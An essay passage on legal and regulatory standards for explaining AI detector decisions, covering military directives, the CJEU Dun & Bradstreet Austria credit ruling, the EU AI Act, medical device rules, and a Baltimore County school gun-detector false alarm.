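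The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons goes somewhat further. As Wood notes, it names explainability as a factor and calls for relevant personnel to be able to explain the technology and data sources. But in a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Officers who follow that guidance have less reason to delay a detector over its poor explanation.

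The ICRC comes closest to making use depend on explanation. In 2021, it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This recommendation isn't binding, and it concerns a weapon's effects rather than its internal calculations. A weapon with an opaque network could meet this standard if users reliably knew what it would do.

For nuclear weapons, governments have concentrated on who makes the final decision. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. But a human also makes the decision in Saltini's story, and the agreement doesn't address how far the person deciding may rely on a warning nobody can explain.

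### A refused phone contract

European law has produced a more precise standard for people affected by automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a phone company's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

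A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said that the customer needed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court saw signs that the information she had already been given was false, because it presented her as very creditworthy although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

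The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports. By this standard, an accurate but unreadable list of parameters does not count. The company must explain which data it used and how, and the Court suggested it could do this by saying how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

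This is a partial explanation, and the suggested form is close to a counterfactual, with the same limits. It also helps only if it is true, and the Court's answer on trade secrets may make that easier to check. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, explains that secrecy doesn't prevent a company from giving the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Someone outside the company could then compare the explanation with the calculation.

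The AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, providers must state a system's accuracy and the known circumstances that can reduce it. They must also give information that helps explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", an exception that could cover an opaque detector. An amending law in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

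Article 86 also covers only the listed uses. A borrower who is refused a loan will be able to ask the bank for an explanation, but a patient whose X-ray a network misreads will generally have no such right under this article, because the network counts as a regulated product. The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover a launcher detector built for an army.

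EASA separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operations from those that engineers and accident investigators need before and after. The same division would suit detectors generally.

Medical regulators rely more on evidence of performance. The American, Canadian and British principles include the words "when available" to allow for the possibility that a manufacturer may be unable to explain a device's logic. American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the maker of a pneumonia detector can't avoid regulatory review by providing an explanation.

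### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

A false alarm at an American school in October 2025 shows how little an explanation may matter when a decision is made. A network that searches security-camera images for guns flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding an empty crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him.

School security staff had already looked at the image and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert, which makes the detector, said the system had worked as intended because it had passed the image to people to check. Local politicians called for a review.

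The staff recognised the mistake by looking at the picture, without knowing anything about the network. A reliable way of passing on their decision would have spared the student, which supports Wood's emphasis on teamwork. An explanation would be more useful to the engineers, who need to know which other objects and ways of holding them set off the detector. School officials deciding whether to keep the detector also need to know how many false alarms it raises for each real gun it finds.
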